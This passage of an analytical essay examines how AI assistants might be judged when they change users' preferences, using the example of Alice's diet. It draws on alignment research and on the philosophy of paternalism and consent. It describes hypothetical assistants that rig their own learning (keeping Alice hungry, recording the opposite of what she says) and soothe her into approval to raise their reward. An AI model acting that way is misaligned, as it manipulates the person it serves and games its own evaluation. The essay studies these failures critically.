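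A learning process is unriggable if the assistant's actions cannot change what it should expect the process to conclude. Suppose Alice's assistant must learn whether she wants a diet or burgers. Its maximum score is 6 if the answer is a diet and 10 if it is burgers. It can ask her after breakfast, when she will say "diet" nine times in ten, or make her wait until she is hungry, when she will say it only two times in ten. Waiting lowers its score by one point whatever she says.

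| When it asks | Chance she says "diet" | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| After breakfast | 90% | 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.4 |
| Once she is hungry | 20% | 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 9 = 8.2 |

The assistant keeps her waiting. This loses it a point whichever answer she gives, but makes the answer that earns it more reward more likely. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a system may do this, sacrificing reward with certainty under every goal it might have, to push its learning in a favourable direction. The process would be unriggable if the chance of her answering "diet" were the same whenever and however the assistant asked.

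An assistant can still fail Alice even if it can't change the probability of each recorded answer. Suppose she is equally likely to give either answer, and the assistant can decide in advance to record the opposite of what she says. The chance of recording "diet" is one half either way, so the assistant hasn't rigged the result. But suppose the salad bar is shut in the weeks when she wants salad, and the burger place is shut in the weeks when she wants burgers. An assistant that always records the opposite can then fill every order it records, but Alice never gets what she asked for. Armstrong and colleagues mention this kind of complete inversion as a remaining problem.

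The stronger property, being uninfluenceable, rules it out because the assistant must be trying to learn a fact that its actions can't affect, such as what Alice told her doctor before she had an assistant. Keeping her hungry or writing down the opposite of what she says would then be pointless.

Armstrong and colleagues point out that a designer must define much of such a process rigorously in advance. If the process is to ask a parent, the designer has to define "asking" and "parent". For Alice, the definition of "asking" would have to cover leading questions and questions put to her when she is hungry. They wonder whether there might be an "almost unriggable" compromise that is easier to specify and to change later.

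If the assistant is judged by what Alice told her doctor last year, she is held to that answer even if she has since changed her mind. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Armstrong and colleagues proposed a reward function that depends on what would have happened if the system had not acted. This lets Alice change her mind, but the designer again has to work out how she would have lived without the assistant.

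### Approval within a budget

Kanwal and Tran regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, so they limit it without trying to abolish it. Their system maximises its estimate of a person's well-being, subject to several constraints. One requires that the person, in their final preference state, should not be too dissatisfied with how things went:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happened, θ_T is the person's preference state at the end, D measures their dissatisfaction, and ε is the most the designer will tolerate.

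Used alone, this constraint would reward soothing Alice until she approved. A second constraint limits how far the assistant may move her. Let Δ(t) be the distance between the preferences she is expected to have at step t with the assistant and those she would be expected to have under a baseline policy. Then

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ_max, for every t

B caps the total over the whole period, and δ_max caps each step. The final Alice's approval now counts in the assistant's favour only if the assistant stayed within both limits while winning it.

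This combination is attractive because it lets Alice change and still takes her later opinion seriously. But the formulas have some odd consequences. If the assistant makes Alice one point keener on fast food in the first week and she stays that way, the change uses one point of budget every week, so a budget of 12 lasts twelve weeks. A two-point increase that vanishes after a week uses only 2 points. Over a long enough period, any fixed budget rules out every permanent change, including the love of vegetables that Alice's coaching was meant to produce.

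As written, the cap limits how far Alice's preferences can be from the baseline, although Kanwal and Tran say it limits the speed of change. Her preferences could move the full permitted distance in a single week, but they could not go any further even over ten years. The distance is also measured between expected preferences, so an assistant could toss a coin to decide whether to make Alice much keener on fast food or much warier of it, and still leave her expected attitude exactly on the baseline.

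A small change in preferences can also have a large effect on a verdict. If Alice would otherwise have narrowly disapproved of how her assistant treated her, a slight push might be enough to win her approval. And soothing and coaching count equally against the budget if they change her preferences by the same amount.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that they don't specify how to measure the distance between two sets of preferences, how large B, δ_max and ε should be, or which baseline to use. They also leave open how to find out whether the final Alice is dissatisfied, which parts of the past she should treat as revisable, and whether her cravings or her values should count if the two still conflict at the end. They describe these as modelling decisions that involve both moral and empirical commitments. A designer who set the limits loosely enough could satisfy both constraints with almost any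 assistant.

### Where the baseline comes from

Apart from initial reward and myopic training, these remedies mostly compare what the assistant does with some baseline, usually what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe that baseline for Alice, because she lives through the year only once. A developer could randomly choose some people to go without the assistant and see how they change, but this would give the group's average change, not how Alice herself would have changed. The experiment will also get harder to run as more people use AI assistants of some kind. Simulation can fill the gap only if it is built on an accurate account of how people's preferences develop. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't identify the path-specific effects their method needs, except over a single step.

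It may be unclear what counts as doing nothing. On the evening Alice wants fast food, an assistant that does nothing places no order, which is what her first instruction asked for. But if she had never had an assistant, she would presumably have rung the restaurant and eaten the burger. A recommender has to show its users something, so it has no obvious way to do nothing. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and they admit this is somewhat arbitrary. They still think the comparison is useful for theory, and that designers should be especially careful about influence where inaction is hard to define.

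A baseline can also be bad even when it is known. Suppose a recovering addict would relapse without help. Natural-shifts reward would have an assistant serve the preferences she would have after relapsing. The constrained objective would forbid the assistant to prevent the relapse if that meant changing what she wants, and under ParetoUD her relapsed self could veto the attempt. Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline is not enough where someone's existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence, and that protecting the person's agency may then require intervention. They also suggest different baselines for different purposes, such as a human tutor for an educational assistant. That seems sensible, but whoever chooses the tutor also decides which changes in the student count as normal.

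Others have already influenced the person by the time the assistant first meets her. Advertisers have been shaping Alice's view of burgers since she was a child, and a recommender system may have been increasing her desire for them for years. If the baseline includes these influences, a rule that keeps the assistant from changing her preferences also preserves the advertisers' influence. Removing them from the baseline would require judging which influences really belong to her, and might leave her with few preferences.

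Earlier versions of the assistant are among those influences. In Farquhar and colleagues' method, the calculation starts from the person's current state each time the system makes a decision, so any accidental change becomes part of the next baseline. The robot that knocks someone into the river by mistake can then use the short way. A budget could have the same problem. If a company releases a new assistant every year, and each may move Alice half a point from where it finds her, ten of them can move her five points without any exceeding its limit. The company could prevent this by measuring every version against Alice as she was ten years ago, but it would then have to hold her to what she wanted at that time or estimate how she would have changed without the assistants.

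## Which changes in a person leave the later verdict valid

Parents shape much of how their child will later judge her upbringing, yet few people conclude that her opinion of it as an adult is worthless. A developer could likewise accept that an assistant will change Alice, and discount her later verdict only if the change came about in the wrong way. Honest teaching and skilful lying can both lead to approval, so someone has to examine the process to find out which of them produced it.

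### Consent that comes afterwards

In *Paternalism* (1972), Gerald Dworkin defines paternalism roughly as interfering with a person's liberty for reasons that concern only that person's own good. He describes a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will later recognise their wisdom. A mother who makes her reluctant son practise reading, for example, relies on him coming to welcome it. Dworkin calls this later approval future-oriented consent and treats the need for it as a moral limit on parents' power.

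For adults, he asks which restrictions fully rational people would accept in advance, as a kind of insurance against their own lapses, rather than simply extending the wager. This test is closer to a reflective verdict than to anything an actual person says.

Rosemary Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, based the justification of paternalism towards anyone on actual consent. Her condition appears in the notes to Van De Veer's (1979) reply, *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*. A person can meet it by consenting explicitly, either beforehand or afterwards, or by being disposed afterwards to consent if asked or given a relevant piece of information. So the assistant's refusal to order the burger could meet the condition even if Alice never mentioned it again, provided she would have agreed to it when asked.

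One worry is that whether the refusal was justified then depends on later events. If Alice dies before she comes to approve of the refusal, was it wrong to refuse her? Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, replies that prior consent is also subject to chance. Someone might trick a surgeon into believing that a patient has agreed to an operation he actually refused. If we judge the surgeon by what she could reasonably expect, we should judge the assistant in the same way.

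The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* makes the justification for interfering depend less on the person's later verdict. If you pull a stranger off an unsafe bridge and he condemns you for it, his protest makes it wrong to interfere again, but the first rescue remains justified as long as you didn't know he would object. This seems a fair rule for an assistant's first refusal, but it doesn't justify repeating a refusal that Alice has rejected.

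Chwang also separates consent from gratitude. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and neither of you knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into the bag. You can be glad that he did it and still demand that he pay for the bag. In Chwang's sense, you consent afterwards if you don't mind what someone did, to the point of giving up any claim to compensation. You can consent in this way without being pleased. A developer who asks Alice whether she is glad about the salad is measuring gratitude. To learn whether she consents to how the assistant got her to eat it, the developer has to ask whether she minds what the assistant did.

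Chwang allows, however, that refusal at the time can outweigh consent given earlier or later, and thinks sex needs special rules of this kind.

### The brainwashing objection

In her master's thesis, *A justification of paternalism*, Carter (1974) does not count a person's consent as sufficient if someone gained it by "warping" the person's preferences, or if it results from missing information or a logical error. This excludes cases such as a scientist brainwashing people into consenting to whatever he has just done to them.

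Ordinary child-rearing looks a little like brainwashing, because parents restrict their children and also instil the values by which the children later approve of the restrictions. Chwang first tries to treat brainwashing as a case of someone changing her mind, and gives more weight to the opinion she held before it. This works for Alice, who told the assistant what she wanted before it soothed her, but not for a child raised in a cult, who never had an earlier opinion. For such cases, Chwang looks at what caused the consent. Brainwashing bypasses a person's ability to reason, whereas a man you have pulled off a bridge can still think about whether he minds. Chwang admits that he leaves the line between good and bad causes "nebulous".

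Applying Carter's restrictions may also require an answer to the question they are supposed to settle. We can often identify missing information and bad logic without taking sides about burgers. "Warping" is harder to identify, because preferences are warped only in comparison with what they ought to be. If the restriction means that Alice's preferences must not get worse, whoever applies it has already decided which preferences are good, and her later verdict adds nothing. If it only rules out certain methods of changing her preferences, it can be applied without judging what she ends up wanting.

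One way to test for neutrality is to keep the method and reverse the result. Someone who objects to weeks of jokes about people who worry over their diets should also object to weeks of jokes about people who eat burgers. If he objects only to the first, he is objecting to eating burgers rather than to the method. A neutral list of forbidden methods still reflects values, such as honesty and respect for a person's judgement, but these concern how to treat Alice, and people who disagree about what she should eat can share them.

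Dworkin warns that a dispute about what rational people would accept may be a disagreement about values in disguise. In his own example, a driver knows the injury statistics but says that fastening a seat belt is too much bother. Dworkin is inclined to call this irrational, partly because the driver would admit after a serious accident that the bother was not so bad. But he assumes that the driver has the life plans of an average person. Without that assumption, the driver may just have different values.

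### Whether she would have resisted

In 1991, the philosopher John Christman proposed a test that leaves more of the decision to the person. It is a historical account of autonomy, meaning that whether a desire is really a person's own depends on how she came to have it. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's three conditions. Slightly simplified, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

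- she did not resist its development when she paid attention to the process, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention;
- her lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection;
- her reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

Coached Alice does well on this test. She asked for the refusals and noticed each one as it happened. Soothed Alice may have noticed that the assistant was kind about her burgers without realising that it had stopped helping her to eat better, or that its training had rewarded it for keeping her satisfied. If the Alice who gave the first instruction had seen all this, she would probably have resisted.

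But the result depends on when she looks back. Soothed Alice might object in the second month and not mind in the eleventh. Christman's second condition helps if the soothing works by discouraging her from thinking about her diet at all, but it helps less if she can think about it clearly and no longer cares.

*Defending Historical Autonomy* (Christman 1993) leaves two problems open. What a person would have done if she had reflected could depend on irrelevant accidents. People can also value a trait but dislike how they acquired it, as someone might love being able to play the piano but hate the methods of a crotchety old teacher. If the pianist would have resisted those methods, a strict reading of Christman's test implies that his love of playing isn't really his own, which seems wrong. Similarly, coached Alice might love vegetables but resent a year of nagging. Her resentment would then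 count against the nagging, but her enjoyment could still be good evidence about the vegetables.

### Sour grapes

Coached Alice does less well by another test. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Philosophers call such a preference adaptive because it has adjusted to what the person can get. Elster worried mainly about adjustment that happens without the person's awareness, and he contrasted it with deliberately shaping one's own desires.

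Coached Alice lost interest in burgers after her assistant refused them to her, much like the fox. In her favour, she set out to change, so her case is closer to deliberate change. Soothed Alice could order whatever she liked, but she may also resemble the fox if she stopped caring about her health because getting healthier had begun to seem impossible.

Donald Bruckner, in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), argued that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing. A runner who loses the use of her legs and comes to love chess has no reason to disown chess just because she would otherwise never have taken it up. Bruckner separates good adaptive preferences from bad ones by whether the person endorses them on reflection. This test gives a sensible answer for the chess player but doesn't distinguish the two Alices, because each would probably endorse her new tastes.

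Another approach is to ask whether the person can understand why she changed. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, report the philosopher Ben Colburn's argument that subliminal or unconscious influences interfere with autonomy because people can't understand why they have the resulting preferences. If Soothed Alice believes she relaxed because she grew wiser, when the main cause was an assistant trained to raise her satisfaction, her approval rests partly on a mistake about herself.

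### What people want to happen to their preferences

Franklin and colleagues think any ethics of preference change must take account of people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences, much like second-order desires. They add "preference-change preferences", which concern how any preference is formed. For example, Alice might be happy to be persuaded to like vegetables but not to be shamed into it.

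Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, use this idea to criticise remedies such as path-specific objectives, which can remove a system's incentive to change people but can't distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out on mushroom dishes. A recommender that led him to like mushrooms would give him what he wants, while one that avoided changing his tastes would leave him with a dislike he wants to lose.

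Franklin and colleagues say, however, that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference. That rule would help the person raised to despise idleness if she badly wanted a rest. They also point out that the usual conditions for idealisation, such as full information and time to think, are themselves meta-preferences. Some people may feel that their true preferences emerge at more emotional moments.

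Nora Ammann (2023) argues in *1. Premise one*, part of the series *The Value Change Problem*, that human values are malleable. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop abstract, makes the same case and identifies two mistakes an AI can make, changing people's values illegitimately and preventing legitimate changes. Several of the remedies that insulate the judge avoid illegitimate changes by preventing legitimate ones as well.

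Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. One suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening to jazz and going to concerts. Another joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. The third keeps watching jazz videos that a recommender system supplies. Ammann considers the first change legitimate, the second illegitimate and the third somewhere in between. Since all three end up loving the same music, the difference must lie in how they got there. She proposes judging a change by how far the person directed it and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

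By this standard, one objection to Alice's coaching is that she deliberately gave up some of her power to stop when she told the assistant to refuse her later requests. People sometimes want a change they can't abandon halfway because they expect to be tempted to quit. Ammann sees the appeal of such cases but is wary of giving up the safeguard.

Sharma and colleagues, who examined conversations with Claude, turned a similar distinction into instructions for a language model. They told it to treat a new moral position as legitimate development if it fits the user's deeper values. Signs of distortion include a user later feeling "talked into" a position or resenting having deferred to the AI, and the user must also connect this discomfort to the AI's influence. These rules help avoid blaming an assistant without good evidence, but they are likely to miss a fully persuaded user, who has no discomfort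 to report.

### When she approves of the process too

If someone asks Alice, after she has been soothed, whether she minds how she stopped worrying, she may say that she used to be far too anxious and is grateful for the help. That approval may itself be a result of the soothing. We could ask whether she also approves of the standards behind her answer, but the assistant may have shaped those too.

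According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), critics argue that accounts of autonomy that require people to endorse their own desires face a regress, because manipulation can taint the endorsement as easily as the desire. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* presents the worry as a dilemma in which reflection must either go on forever or stop at an arbitrary point.

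The regress might matter little in practice if people's higher-level preferences were very hard to change. Ashton and Franklin describe these preferences as more stable than ordinary ones. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants to eat now, but not her preference for being healthy. However, they concede that a recommender could also try to change higher-level preferences, and that nobody knows how easily it could do so.

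More recent evidence suggests that some fairly deep attitudes can change. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment that used chatbots to try to make some people's moral judgements stricter and others' more lenient, and the resulting shifts persisted for 14 days. Judging an action wrong is different from wanting to have certain desires, so this is only indirect evidence about meta-preferences. But it also shows that a view can last for two weeks after a conversation even if the person didn't reach it independently.

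One reply to the regress is to stop at a fact about the process instead of seeking another approval. Defenders of historical accounts require the person's reflection to be free of certain distorting factors, or to have an adequate causal history. Whether the assistant lied about salt depends on what it wrote, and Alice's forgiving the lie doesn't make it true.

Someone still has to decide which facts matter, so the later verdict is no longer the only standard. The test also can't exclude every influence Alice didn't choose, because somebody presumably taught her to value her health, and excluding that influence would make her first instruction invalid too.

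### Asking first, telling her, and letting her go back

A developer can reduce the problem by getting Alice's approval before the influence begins. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender that could predict how an item would change a user's preferences should ask permission before showing it. They compare this to film classifications, which warn viewers about a film's content in advance. A new assistant could tell Alice that regular reassurance would probably make her care less about her diet, and ask whether she wants that. Given her first instruction, she would presumably say no.

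Advance permission works best when the assistant has not yet influenced the person. If it has already spent a year soothing her, her permission for another year may be a result of that influence. As Chwang notes, someone can brainwash a person into consenting beforehand as well as afterwards. The assistant also has to predict its effects before it can ask permission for them, which is difficult when they build up over hundreds of replies, none of which would seem to need permission on its own.

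Even sincere prior consent can cover too much. Dworkin's example is Odysseus, who tells his men to tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders because he knows the power of the Sirens' songs. He needs this only while his ship passes the Sirens, but Alice's instruction could cover her dinners for years. Dworkin also quotes John Stuart Mill's warning that people's judgement deserves less trust when they decide irrevocably, before they have any experience of it, what will be best for them at some distant time. Alice's consent would be safer if it expired after a month unless she renewed it.

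Disclosure can help while the change is happening. Ashton and Franklin suggest telling users what the system thinks they prefer. If it has inferred that someone loves 1970s musicals, that person can say whether this is right or just an anomaly. Alice's assistant could tell her that she seems to care less about her health than she did in March. It should also show her what she wrote in March, because people in the choice-blindness experiments came to accept views that researchers had falsely attributed to them. Disclosure may not be enough, since Ashton and Franklin hold that people can be manipulated even when they know how the manipulation works.

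Alice also needs to be able to reverse the change. Dworkin gives particular weight to decisions that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible, and suggests a cooling-off period for some of them. A developer could give Alice an assistant that neither coaches nor soothes her for a month, then ask for her verdict again. If her old worries return and she is angry about the past year, her approval depended on continued soothing. If she still approves, the result is harder to interpret, because manipulation can have lasting effects. If Alice was coached, she might go back to eating burgers during that month and still be right that the coaching was good for her.

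Being able to leave also does little for someone who no longer wants to. Koenig (2012), in a thesis on paternalism, argues that an intervention should aim to restore the person's mental capacity enough that she can validly consent after the fact. For Alice, this suggests that an assistant should leave her at least as able to criticise it as she was at the start. Coaching that teaches her how salt affects her condition meets that standard better than coaching that only praises her for obeying.

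Other people can check the process without relying on Alice's approval. An auditor could read the assistant's messages for false claims, and a friend who has known her for years might notice that she no longer talks about things she used to care about. Both would judge partly by their own values, and the friend might just dislike the new Alice, so it would help to give them specific questions, such as whether the assistant hid anything from her or ignored her requests to stop.

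For paternalistic laws, Dworkin puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to interfere and requires them to use the least restrictive alternative that would achieve the same end. If we apply the second rule to an assistant, and sending Alice recipes would have improved her diet as much as refusing her burgers, the assistant should have sent recipes.

On these checks, the coaching Alice requested does better than the soothing she did not request, but different facts could easily reverse the result. If her doctor had told her that worrying was harming her more than the occasional burger, and she had asked the assistant to help her relax, her later approval of the soothing would deserve much more weight. Her later approval of the coaching would deserve less weight if the coaching had relied on invented health scares, even if she had come to enjoy eating vegetables.

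Discounting the approval Alice gives after the assistant has soothed her also doesn't prove that her earlier worries were justified. She might have relaxed about food for good reasons if the assistant had left her alone. And if the assistant now tries to restore those worries, it will be changing her preferences again, this time against her present wishes.

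## Choosing when the three verdicts disagree

An assistant has to act before it can know all three of Alice's verdicts. It can ask for her present verdict, but it has to estimate the reflective and hindsight ones. Each verdict can favour or oppose a choice, which gives eight patterns.

| Present | Reflective | Hindsight | What the assistant might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Reorder her usual groceries |
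| Yes | Yes | No | Help her write a novel, which raises her standards until she dislikes it |
| Yes | No | Yes | Reassure her about her diet until she stops caring about it |
| Yes | No | No | Send her angry resignation email at midnight |
| No | Yes | Yes | Hold that email until morning |
| No | Yes | No | Tell her that her business plan will fail, which she never forgives |
| No | No | Yes | Accept a job abroad that she wanted to decline, though she comes to love the life there |
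| No | No | No | Delete her photographs to free up storage |

The pattern of verdicts depends on which option Alice is judging. She can either send the email or hold it, so whenever she approves of one, she disapproves of the other.

### Four requests

At midnight, Alice asks her assistant to email her manager a furious resignation. Under the present test, the assistant should send it. A calm Alice would probably object to the wording, though she might still want to resign. The assistant can get a fairly good idea of that verdict by asking her at breakfast. Her hindsight verdict is much harder to predict, because she may regret the email or find a better job within a month. She can't unsend a resignation, and waiting eight hours does little harm here.

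On another day, she asks the assistant to stop mentioning her diet and tell her she is doing fine. She approves of this now and probably will in hindsight. The main evidence that she would object on reflection is her first instruction, which may be out of date. The assistant can predict her hindsight approval more confidently than her reflective verdict, but only because it can cause that approval, so its confidence is no reason to give the approval more weight.

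*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) gives the example of Cheragh, who has had a novel in mind for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards above anything the novel could meet, and she would wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had. If she asked an assistant for help, the hindsight test would count against both helping and refusing. Her reflective verdict would depend on how she is idealised. She may still want to write the book if she merely knows that her standards will rise, but she may not if she already has the higher standards.

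Finally, Alice asks the assistant to decline a job in Lisbon. She would still decline it if she were calm and well informed, because she wants to live near her parents. The assistant predicts that if she went, she would come to love Lisbon and be glad she had gone. That is a guess about years of her life, and she might be just as glad to have stayed. The assistant should decline the job as she asked. Still, if Alice were choosing for herself and felt torn, it would seem odd for her to ignore how she would later feel about her choice.

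### Ranking, vetoes and votes

A developer could settle these cases by ranking the verdicts. If the present verdict always comes first, the assistant declines the Lisbon job but also sends the email at once. If the reflective verdict comes first, it holds the email, but even a shaky estimate of what Alice would say on reflection overrides what she has plainly said. Putting hindsight first encourages the assistant to reassure her about her diet, because her later approval is easy to produce.

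The developer could also let any one verdict block a choice. In the table, only the groceries would pass. However, Alice can object to inaction too. At midnight she objects to holding the email, and on reflection she would object to sending it. The developer therefore has to pick a default that needs no approval, which the assistant follows whenever the verdicts conflict. ParetoUD, which gives every reachable self a veto, makes doing nothing the default. Uncertainty makes a veto stricter. If the assistant is 90% sure of each approval, and the three are independent, it can be only about 73% sure of getting them all.

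A majority vote avoids the deadlock and gives a sensible answer about the email. But the reassurance would pass by two votes to one, and one of the votes for it would come from Alice after the reassurance had changed her.

### Weighing the selves

Pettigrew proposes weighing the selves instead. He came to the problem through his own long struggle over whether to adopt a child, since he expected that becoming a parent might change what he valued. He treats a person's past, present and possible future selves as a group that has to make a decision together. The group uses the present self's beliefs about what will happen, but averages the values of its members:

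value of an outcome = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

U₁ is the value, or utility, that the first self gives the outcome, and α₁ is that self's weight. The weights add up to 1. The person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total.

In Pettigrew's main example, Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. At present she values the police job at 3 and the conservation job at 5, because police work would leave her little room for self-direction. If she joins the police, however, she will come to care more about conformity and will value the job at 10. The conservation job wouldn't change her. If she ignores her past selves and gives her future self a weight of w, the totals are

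police = 3(1 − w) + 10w = 3 + 7w

conservation = 5(1 − w) + 5w = 5

She should therefore join the police if w is more than 2/7, or about 29%. The table also includes a version in which police work changes her less, so that she comes to value it at only 6.

| Weight on her future self | Police, if she comes to value it at 10 | Police, if she comes to value it at 6 | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|
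| 10% | 3.7 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 30% | 5.1 | 3.9 | 5 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 70% | 7.9 | 5.1 | 5 |

At a weight of 50%, the answer depends on which future self joining the police would create. Pettigrew also supposes that Aneri the police officer would value the conservation job at only 1, but the calculation leaves this number out because, as a police officer, she never does that job.

For the same reason, Pettigrew rejects "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning, which Harman thinks is usually sound. Pettigrew imagines choosing between a bleak book and a frothy one and having no preference. Whichever he reads, he will be glad he didn't read the other. But the bleak book will leave him in low spirits, and he will put a low value even on the book he chose. The frothy one will cheer him up, so he should read that one. A developer who asked readers only whether they were glad of their choice would miss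 this difference.

### Where the weights come from

Pettigrew suggests that people may give a future self less weight if its values are far from their present ones. His example is Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to give a tenth of his payments to effective charities after he retires. Fernando can't reverse the decision once he has agreed. He wants to agree now, but expects to want the money for his children when he retires. Pettigrew thinks he should sign up.

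If Fernando discounted his retired self's wishes only for being far away in time, a strong enough wish would still outweigh his present one. Under Pettigrew's proposal, a later wish gets less weight the more extreme it is. This protects Fernando's decision only if the weight falls about as fast as the strength of the wish grows.

Such a rule is attractive because it reduces what an assistant gains by turning Alice into a very different person who adores it. But the assistant could get around the rule by changing her in small steps, as it could with a budget on influence. And if the developer sets the weights, the developer largely decides whose side the assistant takes.

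The rule also requires measuring different selves' values on one scale. We can find out how much Alice wants something by asking what gamble she would accept in its place, but this gives each self its own scale. Pettigrew compares the problem to averaging temperatures when half are in Celsius and half in Fahrenheit. He thinks it can be solved and spends a chapter explaining how.

The result can also depend on how finely the person describes the options. Pettigrew imagines deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. At every stage he values being her parent at 2 and not being her parent at 1, so he should adopt her. But if he treats "Sophie is an introvert" and "Sophie is an extrovert" as separate outcomes, and what he wants shifts as he learns which she is, then with equal weights the value of adopting can come out at 0, which means he shouldn't adopt her. Pettigrew replies that the description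 must include everything that any of his selves will ever care about. An assistant that knows him mainly from his messages would find this even harder to do than he would.

### Judging only the life she leads

Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, gives no weight to a self's preferences about lives it doesn't lead. His example is a philosopher who could take a job in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who would come to prefer whichever life he chose. Bykvist thinks we should compare how much the philosopher in Oxford would like his life with how much the fiddler would like his, and that it is a mistake to look for one self who can judge both lives.

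This can lead to a surprising result. The table applies numbers from one of Bykvist's cases to Alice's job offer. A positive number means she likes a life, a negative number means she dislikes it, and zero means she is indifferent.

| | Her view of life at home | Her view of life in Lisbon |
|---|---|---|
| If she stays | 0 | −2 |
| If she moves | 8 | 6 |

Alice would prefer life at home whether she stayed or moved. Yet on Bykvist's view Lisbon is better for her, because she would like her life there if she moved (6) but be indifferent to her life at home if she stayed (0). He also shows that relying on such shared preferences can produce a circular ranking of three possible lives, in which the first is better than the second, the second better than the third, and the third better than the first.

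Carroll and colleagues took the opposite view of the woman whom an assistant could put in a generous mood. They thought the assistant should leave her alone because she wanted to be left alone in either mood. The two positions may be compatible, because Bykvist asks which life is better for a person, while Carroll and colleagues ask what an assistant should do. The assistant might improve her life by putting her in a good mood against her wishes and still have no right to do so.

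Bykvist assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each life and are already rational, autonomous and authentic. He says his account doesn't cover conflicts over time. If soothed Alice's contentment counts as autonomous, and she likes her life more than coached Alice would like hers, his test favours soothing. So anyone applying it would first have to decide whether the soothing left her autonomous.

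He also doubts that idealisation would make a person's possible selves agree. Someone may want to be married only if she would still want it once she was married, so learning that she wouldn't would end the desire. But people often want to live up to an ideal whether or not they will go on holding it. If Alice wants to be an honest person, she wants this even for a future in which she has stopped caring about honesty. Idealised versions of her present and later selves could therefore give different reflective verdicts.

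### Whether the later self has any authority

Pettigrew compares Fernando's decision with Parfit's example of a Russian nobleman. The nobleman, a young socialist who will inherit vast estates, intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he begs her, and asks her to regard the man who begs as a corrupted later self. In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

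Most people think someone in his right mind can release others from a promise they made to him. Parfit makes an exception for cases such as addiction, which clouds judgement. If a friend made you promise never to give him cigarettes, you can refuse when he asks for one without thinking he has become someone else. But the nobleman's judgement isn't clouded. His wife can consider herself still bound only if she thinks she made her promise to a young man who, in a sense, no longer exists.

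Alice's craving may cloud her judgement, so her case is closer to the cigarette case. If her doctor has cleared her and she has calmly changed her mind, it is more like the nobleman's. An assistant should be very reluctant to reason as his wife does. She loved the young man he had been and knew him well. An assistant that could dismiss Alice as a corrupted later self would have an excuse for ignoring any change of mind.

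The opposite worry is giving later selves too much weight. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, describes a reckless young mountaineer who uses no rope and doesn't care that a fall could leave him disabled and in pain. According to currentism, only a person's present desires give him reasons that aren't just means to something else, so if the climber truly doesn't care about his future, his later regret gives him no reason to use a rope now. Sobel disagrees, arguing that if a person will have a reason to get something later, he has a reason now to help bring it about.

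Shemmer thinks Sobel's principle goes too far. Suppose you will one day lose all your intellectual interests and care only about money. It isn't obvious that you should start working now to make your future self rich. A future desire may well be yours, but you needn't act on it yet, just as you needn't celebrate today a birthday that is ten years away. In Shemmer's view, future reasons only sometimes count now. People often misjudge what they care about, so they can have good reason to adopt a stable policy towards their future, such as always using a rope.

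Currentism is less radical for Alice than it sounds, since she cares about her health most of the time. It is also a view about her own reasons, so someone who acts for her might still owe her later self some consideration, much as a trustee owes it to a child, even if she feels no concern for that self now.

### Rules for an assistant that has to guess

A developer can't wait for philosophers to settle this, and so needs rules that work reasonably well under several of these views. The obvious one is for the assistant to ask Alice. This works if there is time, if her answer doesn't merely reflect the time of day or the assistant's earlier influence, and if the question matters enough to justify interrupting her, since she would soon stop using an assistant that asked about every small choice.

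The assistant can also explain the conflict when it asks. For the email, it might say that the wording would be hard to take back and offer to keep a draft until morning. This assumes that the assistant has understood the conflict, that Alice can take in the explanation at midnight, and that one explanation is enough, since raising the matter five times would no longer be informing her.

When the verdicts remain uncertain, the assistant can prefer steps that Alice can reverse, such as saving the draft or suggesting a week in Lisbon before she decides. This rule assumes that waiting does little harm and that Alice will still be a fair judge when she considers reversing her choice. But the job offer may expire while she is visiting, and a transformative choice could change her so that she no longer wants to leave Lisbon, even if she is free to.

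A further rule is to require stronger support as the stakes rise. Let G be the benefit if acting turns out to be right, L the loss if it turns out to be wrong, and p the probability that it is right. Acting is worthwhile on average if pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means

p > L / (L + G)

If a burger would do as much good if it were the right choice as harm if it were the wrong one, the assistant needs to be only a little over 50% sure that it is right. If sending the email wrongly would do nine times as much harm as sending it rightly would do good, the assistant needs to be more than 90% sure. This calculation assumes that someone has chosen a standard for measuring the good and the harm. Once soothed, Alice would put a much lower figure on damage to her health than she would have when she gave the first instruction.

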